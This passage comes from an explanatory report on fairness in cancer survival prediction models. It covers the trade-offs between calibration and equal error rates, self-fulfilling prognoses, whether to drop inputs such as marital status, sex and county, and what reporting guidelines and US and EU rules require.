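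When survival differs between groups, a model cannot generally satisfy all three. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates follows from a few lines of algebra. Take a group in which a share q of patients survive. If the model is calibrated there, its average prediction is q. That average is made up of s1, the average prediction for patients who survive, and s0, the average for those who die:

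q = q × s1 + (1 − q) × s0

Solving for s0 gives

s0 = (1 − s1) × q / (1 − q)

If two groups have the same s1 but different survival rates, their s0 values must differ, unless s1 = 1, in which case the model gives every survivor 100% and everyone else 0%.

For example, suppose that 62% of married and 52% of unmarried patients survive five years, and that each group's average prediction matches its survival rate. If survivors in both groups have an average prediction of 70%, the average for patients who died is 49% among the married and 33% among the unmarried. A developer could close this gap by raising the predictions of unmarried patients, but those predictions would then be too high. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that the same conflict arises for error rates, and that only perfect prediction or equal survival rates avoid it.

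*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* shows how large the conflict can be. Its screening model was well calibrated for both Black and Asian women when it included race and ethnicity. But among annually screened women who developed advanced cancer, it placed 75.3% of the Black women and only 6.1% of the Asian women in its intermediate- or high-risk categories. Without race and ethnicity, the figures were 47.5% and 16.7%. The gap in true-positive rates shrank from 69 to 31 percentage points, so the model without race and ethnicity is fairer by that standard, but it missed another 28 of every 100 Black women who developed advanced cancer.

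Counterfactual fairness conflicts with calibration for a related reason. If being unmarried lowers survival by 10 percentage points on average, a model that leaves out this effect entirely must be too optimistic about unmarried patients, too pessimistic about married ones, or both.

People therefore have to choose between equal error rates and calibration. Wang and colleagues prefer equal error rates for rationing, because when places are limited, how patients are ranked matters more than their predicted percentages. Khor and colleagues note that medicine often treats calibration as essential, because it covers the whole range of risk rather than one cut-off. The case for calibration is stronger in counselling, because a patient gains nothing from a figure made inaccurate to balance errors between groups.

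### The same prediction can help or harm

Consider two patients with the same tumour, one married and one widowed. With a hazard ratio of 1.25 for widowhood, a model that predicts 60% five-year survival for the married patient predicts 52.8% for the widowed one. If a hospital offers surgery only to patients above 55%, the widow isn't offered it. If the hospital instead uses the same model to offer home visits and transport to patients below 55%, she is offered them and the married patient isn't.

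Leaving marital status out reverses both results. If three in ten patients like these are widowed, a model without the field predicts about 57.8% for each of them. The widow gets the surgery but loses the extra support, although she is more likely than her neighbour to need it.

The surgery rule is also flawed because predicted survival does not measure how much a patient would gain from an operation. Suppose that both predictions are for patients who have no surgery, and that surgery multiplies the death rate by 0.7 for everyone. Surgery would then raise the married patient's chance of survival from 60% to 70%, and the widow's from 53% to 64%. The widow would gain slightly more, but the hospital would operate only on the married patient.

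The reason for the survival gap also matters. If widowed patients more often die of heart disease, an operation on the tumour may do less for them, and a surgeon has some reason to take widowhood into account (though examining the patient's heart would be better). If they die sooner because doctors have undertreated unmarried patients, the rule repeats that undertreatment.

Wang and colleagues make the same point about risk scores in general. A higher score can lead to harsher treatment in a criminal court and to earlier help in a hospital. They also distinguish between resources that patients compete for, such as places on a waiting list, and cheap services available to everyone eligible. How a score ranks patients from different groups relative to each other matters a great deal for a waiting list, but much less for a service without a limit.

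Scarcity can turn a modest gap in risk into a large gap in who gets help. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, model two groups whose average risk differs by Δ standard deviations. A programme accepts only patients whose risk score is above a cut-off c, and the score's accuracy ρ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). For high cut-offs, the ratio between the two groups' chances of a place grows roughly in proportion to

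exp(c × ρ × Δ)

With a gap of half a standard deviation, the exact ratios are as follows:

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the lower-risk group's average | Accuracy 0.4 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

A more accurate score therefore widens the gap, most of all when places are scarce. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in SEER data on 118,662 white and 16,820 Black women with breast cancer. Their model's average predicted five-year mortality from the cancer was 32.5% for white women and 41.8% for Black women. Both figures are well above real breast cancer mortality, so the pattern deserves more weight than the numbers. When they added random noise to the scores, selection became more even.

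This does not mean that hospitals should prefer inaccurate models. If the programme offers extra help to high-risk patients, the wider gap sends more help to Black women, who die more often, while a noisier model would send some of that help to women who need it less. If the hospital instead reserves a scarce treatment for patients with the best prognosis, the same gap excludes Black women, and a more accurate model excludes more of them.

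### Predictions that make themselves true

Withholding treatment because a model predicts poor survival can make that prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to patients with end-stage cancer who have a good predicted chance of living six months, to spare the others its side effects. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

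An invented example shows why the usual checks could miss this. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones lived six months. Under the new rule, the hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients whose predicted chance of living that long is below 50%. Only 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now live six months, 20 fewer than before. Yet the model ranks patients more successfully, with its AUC rising from 0.65 to 0.75, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

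van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is a general result in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes/no input and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient and the hospital gives it only to those with a good prognosis, the AUC never falls after the model comes into use. Whether that is good news depends on the earlier policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means that untreated patients are doing worse. If it used to treat no one, a higher AUC means that treated patients are doing better.

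A calibration check would reveal the harm at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. The researchers also proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after it comes into use has changed no treatment that mattered. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. It is a good sign if more of the patients whose treatment changed survive than the model predicted, and a bad sign if fewer do. Retraining the model on the new records destroys this evidence. The updated model would predict 20% for fast-growing tumours, match the data and give the hospital even more reason not to treat them.

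The same could happen with marital status or county type, and the researchers warn of it for groups that have received poor care in the past. Doctors already have scores for the use the researchers have in mind, such as the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor prognosis.

Leaving out marital status would reduce this danger for widowed patients, but the danger can also arise without any personal details, as in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose evaluating the decisions as well as the predictions. Ideally, a trial would give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and compare how their patients fare. They also recommend models that estimate each patient's outcome with and without treatment, which would avoid the mistake in the surgery rule.

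### What happens when developers drop an input

Khor and colleagues meant their colorectal cancer models to guide how closely doctors follow patients after surgery. Including race and ethnicity improved calibration for Black patients, but the results are different for error rates. The researchers flagged everyone with a predicted risk of recurrence above 5%. They chose this low cut-off because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. In the table, a missed recurrence is an unflagged patient whose cancer returned, and a false alarm is a flagged patient whose cancer did not return.

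| Group | Missed, race left out | Missed, race included | False alarms, race left out | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Including race narrowed the largest gap in missed recurrences slightly, from 8.9 points to 7.6, and widened the largest gap in false alarms from 5.6 points to 17.8. Multiplying these rates by the number of recurrences in each group suggests that the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among white patients and about ten fewer among everyone else. The total hardly changed. (The groups are small, and the margin of error for the 10.0% figure runs from 2.3% to 18.8%.)

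Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. On a scale where 100% is the best possible result, the model without race scored 65.4% and the model with race 64.6%. Including race improved the score for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for white and Black patients. Following every Hispanic patient closely would have scored 67.5%, higher than either model, so using no model was the best choice for them at this cut-off.

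The conclusion that including race made the model fairer on several measures is therefore correct, but it depends on the choice of measures. Including race directs more close follow-up to patients from minority groups, which helps them if follow-up is mainly a benefit and harms them if it is mainly a burden.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a developer leaves out sex. Their data concern deaths from all causes, not cancer, among 7,874 people aged 50 or over in Olmsted County, Minnesota. They split the C-index according to the groups of the two people in each pair:

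C(a, b) = P(person i has the higher predicted risk than person j | i dies before j, i in group a, j in group b)

C(man, woman) is the share of correct rankings among pairs in which a man died before a woman, and C(woman, man) is the share among pairs in which a woman died before a man. The ordinary C-index is a weighted average of all such figures, so it can look acceptable even when one of them is poor.

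| Cox model | C(man, woman) | C(woman, man) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex included | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Sex left out | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Sex left out, blood values altered | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

With sex as an input, the model did worse than chance whenever the woman died first. Leaving sex out removed nearly all of the gap. The researchers then added 1 to one blood protein measurement and subtracted 1 from another for every woman, so that a person's sex could be inferred from the blood values. Without sex as an input, the model then had a gap of 0.31.

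That last row shows that leaving out a field can fail when other inputs reveal it, but not how often this happens, because the researchers created the link. In cancer registries, sex and marital status are related to stage, treatment and insurance, but much more loosely than in the altered blood data. County type may be the easiest of these inputs to reconstruct, since models often include county income and distance to the hospital.

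The gap does not prove that the model with sex was wrong, either. If men die earlier on average, any model that gives them a higher risk will do better on mixed-sex pairs in which the man died first and worse on those in which the woman did. Wang and colleagues derive this trade-off mathematically, and show that the weight for sex does not affect rankings within one sex because it shifts everyone of that sex equally. In their data the C-index was 0.60 among men and 0.67 among women, with or without sex in the model. The other inputs were weak predictors, so the weight for sex probably decided the ranking in many mixed-sex pairs.

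Using sex need not produce a large gap if the inputs are better. The American Heart Association has separate cardiovascular disease risk equations for men and women, and the gap for these equations was 0.06 in about 20,000 US patients.

### The case for leaving them out

Some objections to using personal details apply even if the model is accurate. Khor and colleagues summarize the arguments against using race, some of which carry over to marital status and place of residence. One is that it amounts to profiling, since doctors treat an individual according to the average of a group. A widow whose three daughters live nearby has her prognosis lowered as much as one who has nobody. Defenders can reply that every prediction relies on averages, including those based on cancer stage. But stage describes the patient's disease, while marital status is only a proxy for help at home.

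Khor and colleagues also report the concern that putting race into a formula makes a social category look like a biological one. This objection applies less to sex, some of whose influence is biological, than to a county code. If a calculator regularly shows lower survival for people from one area, doctors may come to see its residents as poor prospects, and residents may conclude that treatment isn't worth the journey. This stigma would do harm even if the survival estimates were accurate.

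Leaving these inputs out may also lose very little accuracy. In lung cancer, where the hazard ratio for unmarried patients is about 1.11, changing "married" to "unmarried" lowers a prediction of 60% to 56.7%. With a cut-off of 55%, the change moves only patients whose prediction as a married person would be between 55% and 58.4% below the cut-off. For such a small gain, a developer who uses marital status has to accept the risks of stereotyping, of an unstable weight and of a real disparity that may have changed since the data were collected.

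However, a small change in the AUC is weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. In the breast cancer screening model, leaving out race and ethnicity lowered the AUC only from 0.682 to 0.677, but the model then badly underpredicted advanced cancer in Black women. Developers who argue that an input adds too little to include should also count how many decisions would change without it.

Leaving these inputs out can also hide a disparity. Khor and colleagues cite research on the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. After race was removed from the equation, the estimates showed smaller differences between Black and white patients in the risk of kidney failure, which could draw attention away from the real gap. Similarly, a cancer centre that never records marital status or county type could lose sight of which patients do badly. It can avoid this by collecting the information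 for monitoring without using it in individual predictions.

On these arguments, the case for leaving an input out is strongest for marital status in cancers where its effect is small, and weakest for sex in cancers where the survival difference is large and found in many countries. Place of residence falls in between, because doctors should plan for a patient's long journey to hospital but not for the average income of the patient's neighbours.

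### Training models to be fairer

Besides using an input freely or dropping it, developers can change how the model learns. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this on National Cancer Database records of 418,968 men who had had their prostate removed. The inputs included age, insurance, area income, distance to the hospital and rural-urban category, but not race. The baseline was a neural network version of the Cox model.

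The penalty method adds a term to the quantity that the network minimizes in training:

Σ (mean predicted log-hazard in group k − mean predicted log-hazard overall)²

The sum runs over the racial and ethnic groups, so it penalizes the network whenever one group's average predicted risk differs from the rest. The worst-group method instead concentrates training on whichever group the network currently fits worst. Neither method requires a new patient's race to make a prediction.

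Each group's C-index in the table counts only pairs of one patient from the group and one from outside it. The calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed survival.

| Measure | Baseline | Penalty | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index, all patients | 0.694 | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| C-index, white patients | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| C-index, Black patients | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
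| C-index, Hispanic patients | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| Calibration error, white patients | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Calibration error, Black patients | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Calibration error, Hispanic patients | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |

The worst-group method put about two more pairs per hundred in the right order for Black patients, but half a pair fewer per hundred overall. Among the quarter of patients whom the baseline model placed at highest risk, Black men died significantly sooner than the others, so a hospital that offered support according to the model's scores would have underestimated their need. After either kind of fairness training, the difference within the highest-risk quarter was no longer significant.

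Even for white patients, the calibration error was 0.43, which means that predicted survival was off by 43 percentage points on average. The models' overall Brier scores were about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting 50% for everybody. Do and colleagues correctly conclude that fairness training did not meaningfully harm overall calibration, but calibration was already poor without it. The models could help to rank patients, but their percentages are too inaccurate to quote to a patient.

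The penalty method is also flawed in principle because it pushes the groups' average predicted risks together, although Black men in these data actually had lower survival. A strong enough penalty would equalize the averages by making the model wrong for everyone. The worst-group method does not require equal predictions. *Fairness in survival outcome prediction for medical treatments* argues for this approach in cancer, saying that developers should improve predictions for the group that fares worst rather than equalize errors by making other patients' predictions worse.

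Changing only the mix of patients in the training data seems to achieve less. *Predicted Survival After Radical Prostatectomy Varied by Race*, an earlier Massachusetts General Hospital study of 68,630 men who had this operation, reports that performance within each racial group was about the same whether the researchers trained the model on the natural mix, on equal numbers from each group or on one group alone. The score for African American patients was 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, respectively.

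Researchers have tried two other methods on SEER breast cancer data. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses 28,018 patients and guards against the worst error in any sufficiently large subgroup, so the developer does not have to name the groups in advance. It often gave fairer results without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairness-aware survival modelling (FASM) aims to rank patients fairly across racial groups as well as within them, and its developers report fairer rankings with overall accuracy similar to ordinary models. Xie and Ge (2025), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis*, criticize existing methods for often neglecting fairness at the times when people make decisions. A model could be fair on average over ten years but unfair in predicting six-month survival, on which a patient's access to hospice care depends.

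#### A fairer model that predicts almost nothing

*Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* (Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of five-year survival for 16,481 patients whose bladders had been removed. The final version is online. The researchers measured fairness with the equalized odds ratio, which compares true-positive and false-positive rates between groups and is 1 when the rates are equal. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of predicted deaths that actually happen.

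The researchers compared three remedies and chose a correlation remover, which subtracts the part of each input that a linear formula can predict from sex and race. Of the other two, one reweights the patients during training and the other sets a separate cut-off for each group.

| Model | Equalized odds ratio | F1 score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.619 | 0.860 | 0.830 |
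| Correlation remover | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.819 |
| Reweighting | 0.667 | 0.861 | 0.807 |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.889 |

The model became fairer without losing accuracy, but it barely distinguished patients who died from those who survived. About 75% of the patients died within five years, and the baseline model also predicted death for 83% of those who survived. Predicting death for every patient would give an F1 score of 0.85 and an equalized odds ratio of exactly 1. A model this close to a constant prediction has little accuracy to lose by becoming fairer.

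The improvement in fairness may also be partly chance. Only 48 of the patients were Asian women, so the test set contained about ten of them, of whom about three survived. If the ratio compares all combinations of sex and race, one patient could change it substantially. The correlation remover is also questionable in bladder cancer, where women tend to have more advanced tumours. Because it removes the link between sex and stage, the model receives a slightly milder stage for women than they actually have, which hides a medical fact to balance the errors.

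Carbunaru and colleagues acknowledge that some unfairness remained and that performance fell in certain subgroups. They say they chose equal error rates because they considered wrong predictions of death and of survival equally important. A hospital using the model to decide who receives further chemotherapy might weigh the two errors differently.

#### A mortality model that met its target

Some models have small gaps between groups without any special training. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (2024), Ganta, Kia and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York tested a random forest that predicts which patients with solid tumours will die within 180 days, so that doctors can prioritize conversations about serious illness. They decided in advance that the model would be fit for use only if its fairness ratios between racial groups were at least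 80%. The test data covered 43,274 patients, of whom 11.1% died.

The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.77 across the reported groups. Among patients who died, the model had flagged Black patients 0.96 times as often as white patients. The ratio that also accounts for false alarms was 0.87, and the ratio of flagging rates among all patients, whether or not they died, was 0.86. All of these met the target, and Ganta and colleagues concluded that there was no racial bias.

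The 0.86 ratio is within the limit but would have missed a target of 90%. Its margin of error runs from 0.82 to 0.89, so the difference between Black and white patients is unlikely to be chance. The near-equal true-positive rates are more reassuring, because they mean that Black patients who were close to death were almost as likely as white ones to be put forward for a conversation. The primary measures did not include calibration, so they don't show whether a predicted risk of 30% means the same for both groups. That matters less for deciding whom to talk to first than for deciding what the doctor then says.

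## What should developers report, and what do the rules require?

To decide whether a model may use marital status or county type for a given purpose, a hospital needs to know how much that variable changes the predictions, and for which patients. Few published studies report this.

*Machine Learning Techniques Used for the Identification of Sociodemographic Factors*, the 2026 systematic review, covers 19 studies selected from 328 records in a search of six databases up to October 2024. Eleven studies came from the United States and four from Iran. Thirteen used random forests. Eight used ten-fold cross-validation, and few tested their models on outside data. For two studies, the only validation listed is a ranking of the inputs or a plot of how predictions respond to them, which shows what a model relies on but not whether its predictions are right. A third study had no formal validation.

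The nineteen studies don't cover every cancer model that uses personal details, because the search looked for phrases such as "sociodemographic factors" and "social determinants". Many prognosis models include sex or marital status as routine fields without using such phrases. The studies also cover outcomes other than survival, such as late diagnosis and hospital readmission, and only one lists a random survival forest or a Cox model.

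The reviewers recommend that all studies report the same minimum set of patient characteristics: age, sex, race or ethnicity, education, income, rurality and health insurance. Marital status is not on the list, although it ranks high in several of the models described earlier. The reviewers also want calibration by group, tests at several centres, and a model card, a short public document describing a model's limitations.

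### What the guidelines cover

Three sets of recommendations cover this kind of reporting, all voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging how well developers built and tested a model. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who compile health datasets and 11 for people who build AI with them. Experts voted on draft items for all three over several rounds.

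#### Defining the input and justifying it

Collins and colleagues ask authors to define every input and state how and when it was measured (item 9b). For marital status in SEER, authors would list the categories and explain that the field gives the patient's status at diagnosis. Moons and colleagues ask whether researchers defined and assessed each input in a similar way for all patients. For race in the National Cancer Database, the answer is probably no, because hospitals determine it in different ways.

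Alderman and colleagues also say that dataset documentation should state whether a fact describes the individual or a group (1.2b) and disclose any merged categories. The first recommendation would make clear that SEER's income field is a county figure. Under the second, the Kentucky registry study would have to disclose that it grouped patients living with a partner with those of unknown marital status.

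The guidelines differ more on what developers should say about why they included an input. Collins and colleagues ask how developers chose their initial inputs (item 9a), and give "all available predictors" as an example answer. A developer who used every field in the registry can therefore comply without explaining why marital status belongs in the model. Alderman and colleagues want developers to report and justify any use of a relevant personal attribute, whether as an input, a proxy or the outcome to predict (2.2c). They warn that leaving an attribute out may not be enough if other data, such as insurance status, are closely linked to it. Their examples of relevant attributes include sex and marriage status but not place of residence, though the list is open-ended and they mention elsewhere datasets that leave out people in remote areas.

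#### Checking the records

Under items 7 and 8a of the checklist, authors report whether data checks and outcome assessment were similar across sociodemographic groups. A developer whose registry misses more deaths among Hispanic patients than among white ones would have to say they were not. Moons and colleagues have readers ask much the same question, and also whether developers handled censored patients appropriately. Poorhasani and Iancu excluded most of their censored patients, which would be hard to defend. One "no" answer does not automatically condemn a study, since the reader weighs all the answers in each area before rating it.

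Both teams cover the distortion caused by giving a rare outcome extra weight in training. Authors should report how they corrected the percentages afterwards (item 13), and readers should check that they did.

#### Performance and fairness by group

Item 23a covers performance, with margins of error, for "key subgroups", but authors decide which groups are key. A paper could give results by sex and race and omit marital status, even if marital status is an input. Alderman and colleagues make such omissions harder by asking developers to name the groups at risk in advance (2.2a), report results for each (2.2d), and look for unexpected gaps in other groups (2.2e).

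Item 14 of the checklist covers any methods developers used to address fairness, so developers who used none have nothing to describe. Alderman and colleagues also want developers to describe these methods, explain why they used them, and report any cut-offs that differ between groups. They do not endorse the methods, because researchers still disagree about whether they are valid.

#### The test that none of them includes

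No item, question or recommendation in the three documents covers the altered-input test. The table shows which parts come closest.

| Information about an input | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and timing | 9b | 2.1, 2.4 | 1.2b |
| Reason for including it | 9a, in part | – | 2.2c |
| Performance by group | 23a | – | 2.2d, 2.2e |
| Missing values | 11, 27a | 4.3 | 1.3c |
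| Change in prediction when the input changes | – | – | – |
| Results without the input | – | – | – |

Reporting performance by group does not show how much a model's predictions depend on a patient's sex, marital status or place of residence. Dooling and colleagues' forest and neural network were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in their sensitivity to one man's marital status. A paper on either model could satisfy every item in the table without reporting that sensitivity.

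Item 22 offers a way round the problem because it covers the full model, as a formula, code or online interface, in enough detail for others to make predictions for new patients. Anyone with that access can run the altered-input test. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring tool that reviewers can use to find out how many studies comply.

For a Cox model, a reader needs only the hazard ratio h. The largest possible drop in predicted survival is

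h^(−1/(h−1)) × (1 − 1/h)

In a Cox model, changing one characteristic, such as marital status, while holding the others fixed can shift predicted survival by at most 3.5 percentage points if its hazard ratio is 1.1, 6.7 points if it is 1.2 and 8.2 points if it is 1.25. Most Cox studies publish their hazard ratios, so readers can work out this limit even if the study did not test it.

### What the law requires

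Legal duties depend on who uses the model, where it runs and what it is for. Most of the relevant rules mention sex, but none of those below lists marital status or address as an input that needs special treatment.

#### American hospitals and insurers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler aids such as paper flowcharts. The duty falls on the organisations that use the tools, which the law firm Crowell & Moring lists as hospitals, other care providers and health insurers in its summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

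The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), requires organisations to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025), and the text was unchanged in February 2026.

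A hospital that uses a prognosis model with sex as an input therefore has to identify the model and address the risk of discrimination. Nearly all cancer prognosis models also include age, which triggers the same duty. Marital status and county type do not trigger it by themselves, but the general ban on discrimination still applies if, for example, a county field stands in for race.

Marital status can also raise a question of sex discrimination. Section 92.208 of the same regulations covers sex discrimination related to marital, parental or family status, according to the list of headings in Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 92*. It is aimed at preventing men and women from being treated differently because of their family situation. In Dooling and colleagues' random forest, being single lowered the example man's predicted survival far more than the example woman's. If a hospital used that model to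 decide who gets treatment, a lawyer could argue that the hospital was treating men and women differently in this way, although the rule's drafters probably did not have interactions inside a random forest in mind.

The rule does not define "reasonable efforts". When the health department issued it, officials said they might consider what information the developer had given the hospital about possible discrimination. A developer's report on how the model uses sex would therefore help the hospital as well as its patients.

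#### Software for health records

A second American rule requires vendors of electronic health records who want federal certification to let users see certain facts about the predictive tools they supply. Hospitals need certified software to receive some Medicare payments. The facts include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, how developers checked its fairness and validity, and whether its inputs include sex, race, date of birth or data on social circumstances. The list does not name marital status.

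*Decision support interventions*, the government's guide to the requirement, defines a predictive tool broadly, as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction or a recommendation. This includes both Cox models and neural networks. But the vendor decides whether a tool meets the definition, and the government does not check individual tools.

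The rule covers fewer tools than its definition suggests. According to *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, the duty applies to tools the vendor itself created, not to those of third parties. Many cancer calculators come from university researchers and run on their own websites, so the rule does not cover them. In December 2025, the health department also proposed dropping the display requirement for predictive tools, so vendors should check the current regulation.

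Certification standards for health IT could eventually make marital status less necessary as an input. The 16 July 2026 version of eCFR's *ONC certification criteria for Health IT* has a criterion for recording patients' social circumstances, including financial strain, education, and social connection and isolation. A field for isolation measures help at home much more directly than marital status does. However, it is useful only if clinics fill it in, and a model can learn from it only after years of follow-up.

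The same standards distinguish a patient's recorded sex from a "sex parameter for clinical use". Developers who include sex as an input should state which of the two the model uses, because they can differ for transgender patients.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prognosis software as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains when software for health professionals falls outside FDA oversight. By law, the software is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

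Under these conditions, a Cox calculator for oncologists with published weights has the best case for exemption. A random forest is harder to review, which weakens its case. A model that predicts survival from tissue slides does not qualify because it analyses images. Software meant for patients does not qualify either, though a general chatbot may not be a device at all if its maker does not offer it for medical use.

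For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that manufacturers report performance for subgroups, including sex, age, race and ethnicity. The draft is not binding, and like the reporting guidelines, it concentrates on accuracy within groups.

#### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, or a safety component of such a device. Most software that informs treatment decisions is in this category. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must examine the data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent them.

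The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on sex. Its list of prohibited grounds does not include marital status or residence, but the words "such as" before the list show that it is not exhaustive.

The Act also requires the data to take account of the geographical setting in which people will use the system. A developer who trained a larynx cancer model in Hungary, where women do better than men, would have trouble justifying its use in Denmark, where there is no gap.

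Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies.

None of these American or European rules requires a developer to change one input and report what happens to the prediction.

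### A report entry for one input

Developers could close this gap with a short entry for each demographic or geographic input. The example below is for marital status in an invented Cox model for colon cancer, with a hazard ratio of 1.2 for widowed compared with married patients. The invented test set has 1,000 patients, a quarter of them widowed and the rest married. The developer first enters all of them as married, then all as widowed:

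| Patients | Five-year survival if married | Five-year survival if widowed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 88.1% | −1.9 |
| 300 | 75% | 70.8% | −4.2 |
| 200 | 55% | 48.8% | −6.2 |
| 150 | 35% | 28.4% | −6.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 6.3% | −3.7 |

The average change is −4.2 points and the largest is −6.6. With a cut-off of 50%, the 200 patients in the third row score above it if entered as married and below it if entered as widowed, so changing marital status can change the result for 20% of patients. With a cut-off of 60%, it would change the result for nobody. The developer therefore has to report this share for the cut-off that doctors will use.

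The full entry might look like this. The last column shows which guideline covers each row. Rows marked "none" are proposals based on the tests described in earlier sections.

| Row | Example | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Input and definition | Marital status at diagnosis, from the medical record, never updated | TRIPOD+AI 9b, STANDING Together 1.2b |
| Reason for including it | Proxy for help at home, which the registry does not record | STANDING Together 2.2c |
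| Change in five-year survival, married to widowed | Mean −4.2 points, largest −6.6 | None |
| Patients who cross the 50% cut-off | 20% | None |
| Calibration by group | Married: predicted 68%, observed 68%. Widowed: predicted 57%, observed 57% (margin of error 6 points) | TRIPOD+AI 23a, STANDING Together 2.2d |
| Results without the input | C-index 0.74 with or without it. Predictions 67% for married and 60% for widowed patients | None |
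| Evidence that the effect is real | Same direction in 96% of refits and in eight of nine held-out regions. Published estimates agree, but most also use SEER | None |
| Permitted uses | Counselling, and offering transport or home visits. Not for deciding who has surgery | TRIPOD+AI 3b, in part |
| If the value is unknown or has changed | Ask the patient. If the answer is still unclear, show both predictions | TRIPOD+AI 27a, for unknown values |

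In the calibration rows, the model without marital status predicts 60% for widowed patients, three points above the observed 57%. With only 250 widowed patients, the margin of error is six points, so the test set is too small to show that including marital status improves the prediction. The developer would need about 1,050 widowed patients to bring the margin down to three points, and a developer with fewer should report the result as inconclusive.

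The row on permitted uses goes further than the guidelines. Collins and colleagues ask for the intended purpose of the model as a whole (item 3b). Restricting a single input is useful because one programme can use marital status to direct help to widowed patients while another uses it to exclude them. The developer can enforce the restriction by supplying two versions of the model, including one without marital status for treatment decisions.

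#### When the value is unknown or has changed

Many calculators offer "unknown" as a category, but doctors should avoid it, because a blank field means something different in a registry than in the clinic. If a patient prefers not to answer, the doctor can enter each value in turn. For someone in the third row, the predictions are 55% and 49%. When discussing prognosis, the doctor can describe both as "about half". If a decision depends on the 50% cut-off, marital status alone would determine it, so the doctor can look for better grounds.

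A woman widowed a year after diagnosis presents a different problem. The model was trained on marital status at diagnosis, so its "married" patients include some who were widowed later. Entering "married" is therefore consistent with the training data, while entering "widowed" would apply a weight learned from people who had already lost a spouse when their cancer was found. Neither prediction specifically reflects the loss of a spouse after diagnosis, and her doctor should ask who can help her now.

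An address can change too. If the field means the county at diagnosis and a patient has since moved closer to a cancer centre, the user should still enter the old county, and the doctor should treat the prediction as a rough guide. The entry should state this, because users would naturally type in the current address.

#### Other inputs and other kinds of model

For place of residence, developers should report the result of changing all the area fields together alongside the result of changing county type alone. If a model covers several cancers, they should report the result of changing sex separately for each cancer, because a single average would hide the reversal in bladder cancer.

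In random forests and neural networks, the largest change in prognosis may occur for a very unusual patient. The entry should describe that patient and give the number of similar people in the training data. A large change based on thousands of single men shows how the model uses marital status, but one based on three is probably noise.

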